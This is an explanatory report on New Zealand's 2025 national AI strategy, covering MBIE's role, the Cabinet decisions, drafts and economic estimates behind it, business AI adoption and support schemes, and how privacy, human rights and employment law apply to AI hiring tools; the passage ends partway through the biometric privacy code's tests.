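# New Zealand's Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment and the 2025 AI strategy "Investing with Confidence"

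## How did New Zealand come to adopt an AI strategy, and what is MBIE's role?

New Zealand published its first national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI), "New Zealand's Strategy for Artificial Intelligence: Investing with confidence", on 8 July 2025. The Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE, or Hīkina Whakatutuki in Māori) wrote the strategy. It came out with guidance for businesses, which MBIE's notice, *Artificial Intelligence strategy and business guidance now available*, presented as practical and voluntary. The strategy mainly aims to get firms to use AI that others have built, and it introduced no new law. Under what ministers call a light-touch approach, the government relies on existing laws, such as those on privacy and consumer protection, and adds rules only to enable innovation or address acute risks. The strategy adopts the OECD AI Principles, a non-binding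 international standard for trustworthy AI, as its ethical framework.

### MBIE and its ministers

MBIE's *New Zealand's Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the ministry as a body that develops and delivers "policy, services, advice and regulation" to support economic growth and wellbeing. MBIE regulates in other fields, but it has no AI rules to enforce because New Zealand has no law written specifically to regulate AI. Its officials advise a minister, the minister takes proposals to Cabinet, and Cabinet decides. When a general law applies to an AI system, the body responsible for that law, such as the Privacy Commissioner, enforces it.

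The Government Chief Digital Officer, an official based in the Department of Internal Affairs, is responsible for AI inside government. The officer helps public agencies adopt AI, writes guidance for them and negotiates with suppliers. *New Zealand’s AI strategy and guidance for business*, an official page on dns.govt.nz, describes MBIE as leading a strategy for the whole country alongside this work. In practice, an accounting firm that wants to use a chatbot looks to MBIE rather than the Chief Digital Officer.

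Each side has its own minister, though Judith Collins held both portfolios in June 2024, as Minister of Science, Innovation and Technology (MBIE's side) and Minister for Digitising Government. Shane Reti took over science, innovation and technology in early 2025, and Collins kept Digitising Government. Reti and Collins resigned their portfolios on 7 April 2026, according to the New Zealand Gazette's *Resignation of Ministers* (2026). In the reshuffle, Penny Simmonds took Reti's portfolio and Paul Goldsmith took Digitising Government, according to the National Party's *PM refreshes ministerial team* (2026). Simmonds was still speaking for the portfolio in June, in the New Zealand Government's *New Science Investment Plan to drive economic growth and prosperity* (2026).

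The election of 7 November 2026 made these arrangements uncertain again. 1News' *Luxon steps in as acting finance minister as five ministers depart* (2026) reported that five ministers, including Goldsmith but not Simmonds, were due to leave office on 8 December. Oliver (2026), in *Luxon appoints Luxon as caretaker finance minister (among other appointments)*, reported that Erica Stanford would act as Minister for Digitising Government from 9 December and that Simmonds would add land information to her existing work. Nobody else received the science, innovation and technology portfolio, so Simmonds still appeared to hold it on 7 December 2026. The caretaker government was putting off significant decisions where it could, and the portfolio could change hands at any time in coalition talks.

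### Early work

Some of the groundwork came from the Artificial Intelligence and Law in New Zealand project at the University of Otago, which brought together lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists with funding from the New Zealand Law Foundation. In *Government Use of Artificial Intelligence in New Zealand* (2019), Colin Gavaghan, Alistair Knott, James Maclaurin and their colleagues examined the predictive algorithms that public agencies use to inform decisions about people. They recommended that agencies open these algorithms to public inspection and that an independent regulator oversee them. None of the Cabinet decisions described below created that regulator. The researchers also doubted that keeping a human in the loop is much of a safeguard by itself, since people tend to defer to the machine. Because they studied AI use in government rather than business, their work is closer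 to the Chief Digital Officer's role than to MBIE's.

MBIE had also tried to write a strategy under the Labour government, working with the AI Forum, the industry's peak body, but the effort did not produce a national strategy. The AI Forum's *Introducing Aotearoa’s proposed AI cornerstones* included MBIE's summary of the plan, which was for government to lead the adoption of "ethical and safe AI" that helps the economy and serves the public good. Tech New Zealand placed the work within a wider industry plan for digital technology.

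### July 2023: a report to come

The first of the three Cabinet decisions came on 24 July 2023, when Ginny Andersen was Labour's Minister for the Digital Economy and Communications. Cabinet noted that AI's opportunities and risks deserved more focused policy work. It told MBIE to report back by early 2024 on a cross-agency work programme, with help from the foreign ministry, Internal Affairs and Statistics NZ. The Cabinet Office's minute, *Additional Item* (2023), gives the programme a wide scope that includes the public sector, the wider economy, governance, social development and national security. Cabinet also agreed to look for ways to take part in international work on AI governance. It did not rule out any policy option, including an AI statute.

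### June 2024: no standalone AI Act

That changed under the National-led coalition, which took office in late 2023. In June 2024, Collins brought a Cabinet paper (a minister's written proposal to colleagues) from the Office of the Minister of Science, Innovation and Technology, titled *Approach to work on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). She argued that New Zealand was behind its peers because people mistrusted AI and businesses were slow to adopt it. In a 2023 Verian survey, over 66% of New Zealanders were extremely or very concerned about misuse, lack of regulation and unintended harm. A Datacom survey of 200 senior business leaders that year found that 49% had not adopted AI or did not plan to. Only 28% of businesses in a 2021 Qrious survey felt they understood AI's legal and ethical implications well.

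Collins also cited a Xero survey in which 78% of New Zealand small businesses worried that AI was outpacing regulation. She took uncertainty about future rules to be the obstacle, and proposed to reduce it by making clear early on that government would regulate lightly. The survey could also be read as a call for more rules.

On 26 June 2024, the Cabinet Economic Policy Committee agreed that New Zealand would take a "proportionate and risk-based approach to AI regulation where needed" (Cabinet Office, *Approach to work on Artificial Intelligence*, 2024) and would prefer existing mechanisms to a standalone AI Act. Collins had given two reasons against an Act. First, the country's privacy, consumer protection and human rights laws are largely technology-neutral, meaning they govern conduct or harm whatever tool a person uses, and Parliament can update them. Second, AI has so many uses that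 a law built on "predicted uses" or "speculated harms" might reach too far and hurt productivity. If problems did arise, she preferred quicker tools such as voluntary guidance, industry codes, technical standards and audit requirements.

The committee also agreed to promote the OECD AI Principles, which New Zealand had already signed up to. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, sets out five values in them:

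- well-being, and growth that is sustainable and widely shared
- respect for human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which covers fairness and privacy
- openness about AI systems, and results that people can have explained to them
- systems that are safe, secure and robust
- accountability for those who build and run the systems

Along with the values, the OECD's AI principles include five recommendations to governments on areas such as research funding and workforce skills. The OECD reviews how far countries have put the principles into practice, but it does not enforce them.

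MBIE had to assemble a work programme across portfolios, which the committee invited Collins to bring back by September 2024. The Privacy Commissioner thought this too slow. He agreed that New Zealand did not yet need an AI-specific law, but he wanted it clarified soon how existing law applied to AI, because organisations were already making decisions about AI without knowing. The committee noted his concerns and added that agencies "may consider" the question.

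Collins's paper briefly discussed Te Tiriti o Waitangi, the 1840 treaty between Māori chiefs and the British Crown that is the source of the Crown's obligations to Māori. She accepted that developing and using AI might create such obligations. After meeting the Data Iwi Leaders' Group (iwi are Māori tribes), she reported a common view that the danger for Māori was being left out of AI's benefits.

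### June 2025: a signal to business

When Reti went to Cabinet a year later, the problem had narrowed to slow uptake of AI and the country's standing abroad. *Going for Growth* (Office of the Minister of Science, Innovation and Technology, 2025) cited a survey in which 68% of small and medium businesses had no plans to evaluate or invest in AI. New Zealanders ranked second out of 32 countries for concern about AI products and services. Skilled people were hard to keep, and the creative sector wanted protection for its intellectual property. New Zealand ranked 40th of 188 countries on one index of AI readiness and 35th of 36 on another.

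On 30 June 2025 Cabinet agreed to publish a strategy that would signal a "light touch, principles-based approach". According to the Cabinet Office's *Going for Growth* (2025), Cabinet also agreed that the strategy would commit the government to rules no more restrictive than those of comparable OECD countries, work on international rules, guidance for business, support for innovation and investment, and more local capability. Any money would come from existing budgets or separate decisions.

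Reti again decided against standalone AI laws, and also against a more active role for the state. When MBIE showed a draft to universities, research institutes and industry bodies in April, they broadly agreed that New Zealand needed a strategy, but many wanted more substantial policy work and public investment in national capability and infrastructure. Reti responded that businesses are best placed to decide how to use AI.

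The Privacy Commissioner had his own comment included in the paper. He still saw no need for AI-specific regulation, but he thought the strategy missed the chance to fully consider risks and the public's concerns. He was also "yet to see work" on where existing rules are effective and where they fall short, and he had asked for similar work in 2024. He suggested updating the Privacy Act as a first step.

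Reti's paper has no section on Te Tiriti. Taiuru (2025) pointed out in *AI and data governance* that the published strategy mentions neither Te Tiriti nor the principles of Māori data sovereignty. Māori data sovereignty is the idea that Māori should govern data from or about Māori people, language, culture and resources.

### Was New Zealand the last in the OECD?

The claim that New Zealand was the only OECD country without an AI strategy appears in Reti's paper, the Cabinet minute and the strategy's foreword. It strengthened the case for a strategy because having one is a criterion in many readiness indices. Reti told colleagues that a public position was important for overseas rankings and for attracting foreign capital. He acknowledged that the strategy's importance was symbolic, while the business guidance was of practical importance.

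RNZ's *Government unveils its first-ever national artificial intelligence strategy* (2025) attributed the claim to Reti. The Global Government Forum's *New Zealand launches its first national AI strategy* (2025) and MinterEllisonRuddWatts' *Government greenlights AI adoption* (2025) repeated it as fact. The repetition adds little, since none of the three government documents gives a list of countries or a source. The answer also depends on what counts as a strategy, because a government can include AI in a general digital plan. MinterEllisonRuddWatts pointed to Singapore's 2019 strategy, which shows that New Zealand was late, though Singapore is not an OECD member. The evidence probably supports only the conclusion that New Zealand was last in the OECD, or close to it.

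### From the May draft to the published text

The strategy changed a good deal in its last weeks. MBIE (2025) released two earlier versions, from April and May 2025, after a request from the AI researcher Andrew Lensen under the Official Information Act, New Zealand's freedom of information law. The May draft of *New Zealand’s Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is the fuller of the two and differs from the July text in both substance and style.

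| | May 2025 draft | Published strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Five policy principles from the OECD, then public services and healthcare | Barriers to uptake, each with a government action |
| Timetable | Table of actions with dates and lead agencies | None |
| Measures of success | AI-related research activity, business use of AI, tertiary enrolments, an international ranking | None |
| Review | Refresh of the actions in 2026 | No date |
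| Stance on regulation | "Proportionate and risk-based", with guardrails where needed | "Light-touch and principles-based" |
| Copyright | Potential review of policy for AI from 2027 | Monitoring of developments abroad |
| National security | A section of its own | None |
| Māori cultural intellectual property | Policy to ease its commercial use and return the benefits to Māori | Work to support appropriate use and prevent misappropriation |

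The missing measures of success probably matter most, because outsiders could have used them to judge the strategy by its own standards. They were a late addition, as the April version of MBIE's *New Zealand’s Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* included neither the measures nor the names of lead agencies. Cutting the healthcare chapter also removed a statement that the government was exploring risk-based regulation of AI medical technology. A passage on jobs, which included MBIE's monitoring of the labour market with unions and employers, was also cut. The May draft did not mention Te Tiriti, so no reference to it was cut.

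MBIE mostly added arguments for why New Zealand should adopt AI and leave building large foundational models to others. The published text explains at some length that such models cost hundreds of millions of dollars and favour big economies. It also has more examples from farming, a comparison with Australian small businesses, and a ministerial foreword promising "unwavering support" for private investment in AI.

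It is not clear when the strategy was rewritten. The version Reti attached to his Cabinet paper had a title very like the May draft's, and Cabinet noted on 30 June that the strategy followed the five OECD policy principles. Cabinet had authorised only "further, minor amendments", but the document published eight days later has a different title and structure. It also lacks a commitment that Cabinet had agreed the strategy would state, to rules no more restrictive than those of comparable countries. Either the changes came very late or the description Cabinet approved was already out of date.

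### How officials used AI to write it

Reti acknowledges in the foreword that the strategy "was written with the assistance of AI", as a way of showing that the government practises what it recommends. A note on the inside cover mentions only help with "some aspects of content ideation", but a case study later in the document describes much broader use. Officials used AI to review literature, survey findings and international practice, then to generate ideas and make the text more readable, and people checked the results.

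When Lensen asked for specifics, MBIE replied in September 2025 that the staff involved got licences for Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant built into office software, around May 2025. The ministry encouraged them to use it to compare documents, generate ideas and images, summarise content, rewrite passages and clarify citations. Until then MBIE had little AI of its own. Its briefing *Use of artificial intelligence relating to the South Island portfolio* says the ministry was only testing Copilot with a small number of staff, while its Digital Futures Policy team was already scoping a national AI strategy. Most of the drafting ran from February to June, so Copilot probably played little part in the April draft but could have played a larger part in the rewrite. MBIE did not identify in its reply which passages staff used Copilot for.

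Lensen had also asked how feedback from consultation shaped the text. MBIE judged the full correspondence too large to process and sent a summary, along with separate comments from the AI Forum and its Māori advisory panel. He then asked whether AI had written the summary. Rae (2025), a manager in the Digital Futures Policy team, confirmed that staff had used Copilot to help write it and had checked the output against the raw data. The chat logs that MBIE (2025) released show an official asking Copilot on 20 August, six weeks after the launch, for a high-level summary with the agency names removed. The resulting summary described general support for the strategy's direction. A Copilot summary in another log includes requests to track AI's effects on employment and the creative sector, and a call for a broader discussion of how much risk the country was willing to take.

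## What do the strategy and the business guidance say, and what has followed?

MBIE argues in the strategy that foundation models, the large general-purpose AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT, are expensive to develop, and that a few technology companies control most of the data needed to build them. MBIE reasons that New Zealand firms can use these models without paying to develop them, and get the productivity gains sooner than if they waited for a local industry to mature. The country can then invest its own money where it has an advantage, such as in farming and health technology.

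This is a good argument against trying to compete with Google or OpenAI, but it does less to settle how much New Zealand should spend on anything smaller, such as adapting existing models or buying computing power for researchers. Most of the firms MBIE holds up as examples build AI products themselves. Halter, which combines AI with wearable technology for cattle, is worth US$1 billion. Toku's software looks for signs of heart and kidney disease in eye scans. Te Hiku Media, a charitable media organisation, made a speech recognition model that transcribes te reo Māori, the Māori language, with 92% accuracy. MBIE accepts that a focus on adoption leaves room for development. It also promises that international collaboration will build local capability "rather than creating dependency", but does not explain how.

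### Four barriers and the government's answers

MBIE blames slow uptake on four barriers and pairs each with an action.

| Barrier | What MBIE thinks holds firms back | The government's answer | New in July 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory uncertainty | Doubt about how existing law applies and what rules may come | Stable, light-touch policy and the OECD AI Principles | No, Cabinet chose this approach in 2024 |
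| Perceived complexity, ethics and risk | Worries about expertise, privacy, security and bias | The business guidance | Yes |
| Lack of understanding and perceived value | Doubt about whether AI would pay for itself | Publishing the strategy | Yes, but the document is itself the action |
| Lack of skills | Too few specialists, and managers and workers who do not know how to use AI | University courses, tertiary funding, company training and help for business advisers | Mostly no |

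The government also promised to remove "unintended and unwanted barriers" to AI from legislation, but MBIE did not name any law containing such a barrier.

The strategy attaches its largest sums to the skills barrier. Budget 2025 had already set aside NZ$213 million for tuition and training subsidies, NZ$64 million for science, technology and other priority subjects, and NZ$111 million to support enrolments. This is general tertiary funding, and MBIE does not say how much will go to AI. The most specific measure is training for the mentors and growth advisers who together support over 5,000 businesses a year. MBIE's one-page summary of the strategy lists one key action for each of the first three barriers but none for skills.

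The third barrier does not fit well with MBIE's own evidence. The strategy cites a survey in which 97% of workers had heard of AI but only 34% could clearly explain it. While still drafting the strategy, MBIE also commissioned or used an April 2025 survey of 500 small and medium businesses by the research company TRA, which found that 94% knew of at least one AI tool. MBIE's *AI adoption by New Zealand small and medium-sized businesses* concludes that awareness "is not the primary barrier to adoption" and points to confidence and capability instead. Raising awareness probably does little for a firm owner who already knows about ChatGPT but cannot see what it would earn.

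The strategy has no timetable, measures of success or new budget for AI. The larger sums it cites are for existing programmes. The government puts NZ$1.2 billion a year into the whole science, innovation and technology system. An estimated NZ$611 million is the total spent since 2019 on AI-related projects approved for the research and development tax credit. The credit is worth 15% of eligible spending, so the public contribution would be at most about NZ$92 million.

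### Where the NZ$76 billion comes from

In the strategy's foreword, Reti writes that generative AI alone could add NZ$76 billion to the economy by 2038. This is the strategy's best-known number, and it comes from Microsoft and Accenture's *New Zealand's Generative AI opportunity* (2024). Accenture, a consultancy, did the analysis. Microsoft, which sells AI tools and the cloud services that run them, describes the report in *Generative AI* as "commissioned for Microsoft".

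Accenture started with more than 19,000 tasks across 400 occupations. It judged that generative AI could automate 14% of them and help people with another 24%, which would free up 275 hours a year for the average worker by 2038. It then used wage data to turn the saved time into a productivity gain, simulated how workers would move between jobs, and added the gain to an existing forecast of GDP. The NZ$76 billion is therefore extra output in 2038 alone, about 15% on top of a forecast NZ$495 billion.

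It is also the middle of three scenarios, which run from NZ$39 billion to NZ$102 billion:

- In the conservative case, firms adopt AI fully within five years and use it only to automate work. Some people lose their jobs and do not find others.
- In the central case, adoption takes 15 years and AI also helps people do their existing work. Everyone who is displaced finds another job, though it may be a worse one.
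- The upside case takes ten years, again has no unemployment, and steers workers into better jobs.

The scenario with the fastest adoption has the smallest gain. The scenarios differ in several ways, so speed alone does not explain this, but Accenture warns that rushing into automation to cut costs would keep the benefits at the low end. Reti used the central figure to argue that New Zealand should "get moving on AI". The model supports careful adoption more than fast adoption, and its central result assumes that the unemployment many people worry about does not occur.

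The figure has since gained some official authority. When the government launched an advice scheme for small firms in January 2026, Reti credited the estimate to the strategy, according to Scoop's *New Pilot Helps Small Businesses Harness AI*. Microsoft has promoted a much smaller number. *Unlocking New Zealand's $3.4 billion AI advantage*, by Sorenson, who runs Microsoft New Zealand, reports a projection by the consultancy Mandala of NZ$3.4 billion by 2035 from AI applications and data centres, which make up over 90% of the potential it identified. Sorenson presented this as unpacking the Accenture figures. The two estimates differ in scope and end date, but Mandala's is less than a twentieth of the other, and neither is a safe basis for planning.

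### How many firms use AI?

MBIE contrasts the 67% of large firms that used AI with the 68% of small and medium firms that had no plans for it. These figures come from separate surveys that asked different questions.

The first is from Datacom, an IT company that sells AI consulting. Datacom commissioned the survey, according to its *AI Attitudes in New Zealand* (2024). Curia Market Research questioned 200 senior leaders in July 2024, all from organisations with at least 100 employees. Two thirds said they used "some form of AI", up from 48% in 2023, according to Datacom's *Big jump in AI usage in Kiwi companies*. That phrase could cover anything from one team using a chatbot to a redesigned business.

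The 68% figure comes from the New Zealand Institute of Economic Research's quarterly survey of business opinion. The telecommunications company Spark publicised it in a release on Scoop, *68% Of New Zealand's Small And Medium Businesses Have No Plans To Adopt AI*, which also advertised a Spark-funded AI course for its business customers. Spark did not give the sample size or say what size of firm counted as small. The 68% had no plans to "evaluate or invest in" AI, and an owner who occasionally used a free chatbot could have honestly agreed with that.

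MBIE compared the 68% with an Australian figure of 38% to argue that New Zealand was behind, but the comparison is weak. iStart's *SMBs reticent on AI* reported that a further 21% of the Australian firms were not aware of how to use AI. If New Zealand firms like these were counted among the 68%, the comparable Australian figure would be 59%. The Australian results also vary because different firms answer each month. The share that did not intend to implement AI rose from 36% in May 2025 to 47% in June. New Zealand may well have been behind, but these surveys are not enough to establish a 30-point gap.

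More recent figures are higher. Datacom's *AI impact in New Zealand* (2026) puts AI use among organisations with 100 or more employees at 91%, from a survey of 207 leaders in July and August 2026. However, 81% were still exploring or implementing it, and the share reporting a transformational effect had fallen since the previous year.

The best source on businesses of all sizes is MBIE's *Business Digital Capability* (2026), a survey of 2,508 owners and senior managers in October and November 2025. About half used AI tools, but the report is inconsistent on the exact share. A chart shows 52% *not* using AI, while the text gives 52% as the share that do. Generative tools such as ChatGPT were the most common, at 37%. Forty-four percent of respondents could not name an AI tool that would benefit their business in future, which suggests that doubts about AI's value persisted after the strategy's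 launch.

None of this shows whether the strategy made a difference, because AI use among large firms was already rising quickly before July 2025 and the surveys of smaller firms used different questions.

### What the business guidance asks of a firm

MBIE's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence guidance for businesses* has three main parts. In the first, MBIE advises firms to work out why they want AI, and to let their principles and objectives guide whether they use, deploy or develop a system. The second covers business foundations, because MBIE sees responsible use of AI as largely a matter of processes a firm may already have. In the strategy, MBIE mentions cybersecurity, privacy and intellectual property as areas the guidance covers. The third part is specific to AI and covers how the systems work and what a firm needs to understand to reduce the risks.

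For example, a retailer that wants a customer-service chatbot might first decide what problem the chatbot should solve. It would then check that its usual privacy and security processes cover the chatbot, and consider risks specific to AI, such as the chatbot inventing a refund policy. There is also a quick-start guide for businesses that only use AI tools.

The guidance is voluntary, so a firm faces no penalty for ignoring it, but the general laws behind much of the advice still apply.

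Many firms could use the guidance. Among the AI-using organisations in Datacom's 2024 survey, 48% had a staff policy on AI, 33% ran awareness training and only 13% had audit and governance frameworks. But the guidance may not reach them. In MBIE's 2025 survey, only 19% of respondents using or interested in AI would turn to government to learn about new technologies such as AI, while 48% would use industry networks and 78% the internet, where some searches will presumably lead to MBIE. These respondents also wanted support that a document can only partly provide, with 52% choosing short online courses and 51% choosing access to expert advice.

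### Advice for small firms

The government started to offer more of that advice in January 2026, with the AI Advisory Pilot. An expert helps a business find uses for AI and draw up a plan, and the government pays up to half the cost, to a maximum of NZ$15,000. The scheme is for established firms with fewer than 50 full-time employees. According to business.govt.nz, it does not fund the development of AI products for sale, which closely follows the strategy's preference for adoption.

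The pilot began with 50 places. MBIE's *More practical AI support for small businesses* announced an increase to 150 in May 2026 because of strong demand. In September the government added another 120 and extended the scheme to 30 June 2027, according to the New Zealand Government's *Government extends AI support for small businesses* (2026). About 150 businesses had joined by then. The Regional Business Partner Network, which runs the pilot, also helped pay for around 650 businesses to attend AI-related courses in the year to June 2026.

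These numbers are small for a national policy. MBIE's *AI-powered tools to support small business growth* (2026) counts around 600,000 small businesses in New Zealand, so 270 places would cover fewer than one in 2,000. If every firm received the maximum, the grants would cost about NZ$4 million. In June 2026 the government also funded AI tools for Business Mentors New Zealand and the regional agency Business South, which could reach more firms at a lower cost per firm.

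### Research, data centres and international work

The strategy's science chapter relies on reforms the government announced in January 2025. As part of a reorganisation of the state-owned Crown Research Institutes, ministers planned a new public research organisation for advanced technology, including AI. MBIE describes a NZ$71 million investment at the Robinson Research Institute as the first step, but that money is for work on superconductors, magnets, cryogenics and processed materials, not AI. AI researchers can apply to the general Marsden Fund, and AI is one of six priorities for 2024–2028 in the Catalyst Fund, which supports international collaboration.

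The strategy has no specific measure for data centres either. It relies on general steps to attract foreign investment: a new agency called Invest New Zealand, faster decisions under the Overseas Investment Act, and an investor visa whose rules the government had already loosened in April 2025. Accenture had listed large onshore data centres among New Zealand's needs, and in 2024 it expected Microsoft and others to open local facilities soon. Mandala's NZ$3.4 billion estimate includes data centres, but it is a forecast of revenue and savings, not a measure of actual investment.

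The main international connection is with the OECD, through its AI Principles. MBIE also promises to take part in the most important international forums on AI governance and to favour work with practical results. It does not name the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group that now works through the OECD, or the Christchurch Call, which New Zealand and France launched in 2019 to combat terrorist content online. The specific commitments are a NZ$12 million research programme with Singapore on AI for healthy ageing, and chairing the Digital Nations group of governments in 2027.

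### Leading by example at MBIE

The government also promised to "lead by example", using AI in ways that private firms could copy. MBIE's experience since then has been mixed. *MBIE abandons AI policy in same month AI expansion recommended* (Pennington, 2026) cites documents, obtained by RNZ under the Official Information Act, which show that around May 2025, as staff were getting Copilot, a new internal AI Council told the ministry to write a policy on responsible use. A working group from six units, including legal, ethics and privacy, prepared the policy, and MBIE consulted on it from December to late January.

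Staff and the Public Service Association, the main public-sector union, made almost 90 submissions. They raised concerns about risk assessment, approvals and training, and about a lack of attention to Māori data sovereignty and Te Tiriti. MBIE dropped the policy in March 2026 without telling staff. It said, and repeated to RNZ on 3 December, that it wanted to "normalise" AI and manage it through existing oversight of technology.

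The government uses much the same reasoning against an AI Act. MBIE's staff still had the ministry's 2025 guidance on Copilot Chat and its general rules for using IT. But the submissions had just identified places where people thought the arrangements fell short, and dropping the policy did not address those concerns. The decision also makes MBIE an odd example for firms, which it advises to think through their purpose and principles before they use AI.

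In the same month, MBIE, working with Victoria University of Wellington, tested Copilot on ministerial correspondence, the letters that officials draft for ministers to send to the public. *Assessing the use of CoPilot to enhance Ministerial processes*, by Templer and Jackson, describes the trial. Seven people used a standard set of prompts to draft replies to simple, moderate and difficult letters. Four of them also had supporting material such as earlier replies and policy documents. Experts and managers scored the drafts out of 30 for qualities such as accuracy, tone and completeness.

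The supporting material seemed to help most with simple letters, where drafts averaged 28 with it and 18 without. For difficult letters the averages were almost the same, at 24 and 23. Drafting was reportedly four to ten times faster, but Templer and Jackson call this evidence anecdotal, and seven people are too few to show much about who benefits.

According to the assessment report that Pennington obtained, Copilot's drafts in the trial also contained made-up information, strayed outside the minister's portfolio, had the wrong tone and left placeholders unfilled. Most participants accepted the first draft or made only minor edits. The assessors thought MBIE's existing review step kept the risk down, but that depends on reviewers knowing the subject well. In interviews, officials worried that analysts would lose a chance to learn if Copilot did the drafting. The assessors' solution was to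 keep new staff off AI for their first six months.

Templer and Jackson recommended that MBIE set up effective governance of AI and be open with the public about using it. The trial report also proposed extending AI to "all common processes" within one to two years. It suggested considering AI agents, which can carry out several steps with less supervision, for briefings and draft Cabinet papers. MBIE told RNZ that these were not its own recommendations, and it did not say whether it had accepted them. However, three MBIE officials were on the project team, and Templer and Jackson describe the ministry as already extending Copilot-assisted drafting to other portfolios. They scheduled tests, starting in November 2026, of an agent-based correspondence system that MBIE is developing with the Government Digital Delivery Agency. In December MBIE said its work on agents was at an early stage and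 separate from the trial.

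## Which laws and rules apply to AI, and where are the gaps?

Suppose a retailer gets 800 applications for 20 jobs in its call centre. It buys an AI tool that ranks CVs, interviews candidates by video and scores their answers, and a manager then meets the 60 people with the highest scores. Spark has described using a similar tool, an AI "smart interviewer", to help shortlist contact-centre staff, according to *AI-assisted hiring*, an article by the law firm Simpson Grierson. New Zealand has no statute about such tools, but several general laws govern how the retailer uses one.

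### Privacy

The Privacy Act 2020 applies to organisations of any size that handle information about identifiable people. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Artificial intelligence and the Information Privacy Principles* treats whatever an AI tool generates about a person as personal information, even if it is wrong. A job applicant's AI-generated score is therefore personal information, as is their CV.

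The Act contains 13 privacy principles. For the retailer, the most important duties are to:

- collect only the information it needs for hiring, by fair means and usually from the applicant
- tell applicants why it is collecting the information and who will receive it
- take reasonable steps to check that information is accurate and not misleading before using it
- use the information only for hiring or a directly related purpose, which may rule out letting the supplier train its model on old CVs
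- let applicants see the information it holds about them and ask for corrections

Since 1 May 2026, an organisation has had a similar duty to inform people when it gets their information from somebody else. This matters if the tool also gathers material from applicants' social media.

Accuracy is probably the hardest duty to meet. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner gives the example of screening job applications, where it warns that AI's track record "is not good". It advises that automated decisions will generally need review by people with enough authority and time to do it properly. The retailer's manager interviews the top 60 applicants, but this does not meet the standard because nobody has reviewed the decision to reject the other 740.

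The guidance is the regulator's view of what the principles require and has no separate legal force. The regulator also expects organisations to assess the privacy impact before using AI, but *AI and Privacy in New Zealand* (Massey, Pool and Hemingway, 2026) points out that these assessments are not mandatory.

A rejected applicant can complain to the Privacy Commissioner, who can investigate and try to settle the matter. If that fails, the applicant can go to the Human Rights Review Tribunal, which can award damages. For most breaches the applicant has to show some harm as well as the breach.

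### Discrimination

Section 22 of the *Human Rights Act 1993* (NZLII, 1993) prohibits employers from refusing available work to a qualified applicant on a prohibited ground. Business Central's *Discrimination in Employment* (2022) lists 13 grounds, including sex, age, disability and family status. Section 22 also covers anyone acting on the employer's behalf, which might include a software supplier in some cases, but the lawyers interviewed in HCAMag's *AI recruitment boom puts NZ employers on legal notice* say the legal risk stays with the employer.

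A tool can discriminate without anyone intending it. If the retailer's managers used to prefer CVs without career gaps, a model trained on their decisions will tend to rank applicants with gaps lower, including parents returning to work. This could be indirect discrimination, which Mondaq's *Take care when dealing with job applicants* describes as a neutral requirement that in effect excludes people on a prohibited ground. The employer may have a defence if it can show a good reason for the requirement.

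Interview questions can also be unlawful. According to Employment New Zealand, an MBIE website, an employer may not ask an applicant questions that indicate an intention to discriminate. The retailer would break this rule if its chatbot asked women whether they planned to have children.

Discrimination is harder to prove because the applicant sees only a rejection email, while the retailer and its supplier hold the data on all 800 people that might reveal a pattern. B2B News' *A million applicants, zero guardrails* notes that the Human Rights Act was not designed for algorithmic personality assessment. Another B2B News article describes two cases from the media as "textbook" material for a complaint: a 51-year-old whom employers rejected six times and a dyslexic teenager marked down for traits linked to his disability. Neither example is a tribunal ruling, and the teenager seems to have the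 stronger case, since six rejections do not by themselves show that age was the reason.

An applicant can complain to the Human Rights Commission. The parties have to try mediation before the case can go to the Human Rights Review Tribunal, which also hears privacy cases.

### Employment law

The Employment Relations Act 2000, which MBIE administers, offers outside applicants much less because its main duties are owed to employees. Strydom (2026), in *What the Commerce Commission's Guidance Means for Employers*, explains that when an employee challenges a dismissal, the Employment Relations Authority asks whether a fair and reasonable employer could have acted that way. An employer proposing to end someone's job must also normally show them the relevant information, which may include an AI analysis, and let them comment.

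An employee who applies for promotion through the retailer's tool can take a discrimination claim to the Authority instead of the human rights bodies. An outside applicant whom the tool rejects cannot go to the Authority, because they never became an employee.

The Fair Trading Act 1986 gives outside applicants some protection. Section 12 bans misleading conduct about the terms or nature of a job on offer, so the retailer could be liable if an AI-written advertisement promised flexible hours that the job did not have. The Commerce Commission, the competition and consumer regulator, enforces the Act.

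### What the retailer does not have to do

| What an applicant might want | What the law requires of a private employer | What the privacy regulator advises |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that AI is involved | Notice of why it is collecting information and who will receive it, with no express duty to mention AI | Tell people how, when and why it uses the tool |
| An explanation of the rejection | No general duty, though applicants can ask for the information it holds about them | Prepare a process for access and correction requests |
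| An independent audit for bias | No duty | Test and audit the tool where the risk justifies it |
| Review by a person | No express duty, though the accuracy principle may make review necessary in practice | Provide effective human review of automated decisions |

B2B News reports that New Zealand has no mandatory disclosure, right to an explanation or audit requirement. This is broadly right, but it understates the protection the Privacy Act gives. A job applicant who asks for their score may well get it, and an employer that hides the purpose of a video interview is likely to breach the Act's notice principle. The larger weakness is that applicants may not know they were scored.

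From 10 December 2026, Australia's amended privacy law will require organisations to disclose in their privacy policies that they use computer programs to make or support decisions that could significantly affect people. Buddle Findlay's *AI In The Machine* warns that the duty can also apply to New Zealand organisations that handle the information of people in Australia. A retailer hiring in both countries might therefore have to disclose its use of such programs to Australian applicants but not to New Zealand ones. The European Union goes further by classifying recruitment tools as high-risk and imposing duties on transparency and human oversight.

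### Stricter rules for faces and voices

Another set of rules, this one binding, applies to the video interviews. The Privacy Commissioner issued the *Biometric Processing Privacy Code 2025* on 21 July 2025, less than two weeks after MBIE published its strategy. The Code covers the automated analysis of physical and behavioural features, such as faces, voices and typing patterns, to identify or categorise people. The Commissioner said in *Privacy Commissioner announces new rules for biometrics* (2025) that the Code "has the force of law". It replaces the ordinary privacy principles for this kind of processing.

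The Code took effect on 3 November 2025 for new uses. Organisations that already used biometrics had until 3 August 2026 to comply. Before collecting biometric information, an organisation now has to meet four tests:

1. It has a lawful purpose connected with its work.
2. The processing is necessary, which means that it is effective and that no reasonable alternative would work as well with less risk to privacy.
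3. The organisation has put reasonable safeguards in place.
4. It has reasonable grounds to believe that the processing is proportionate to the likely effects on people.

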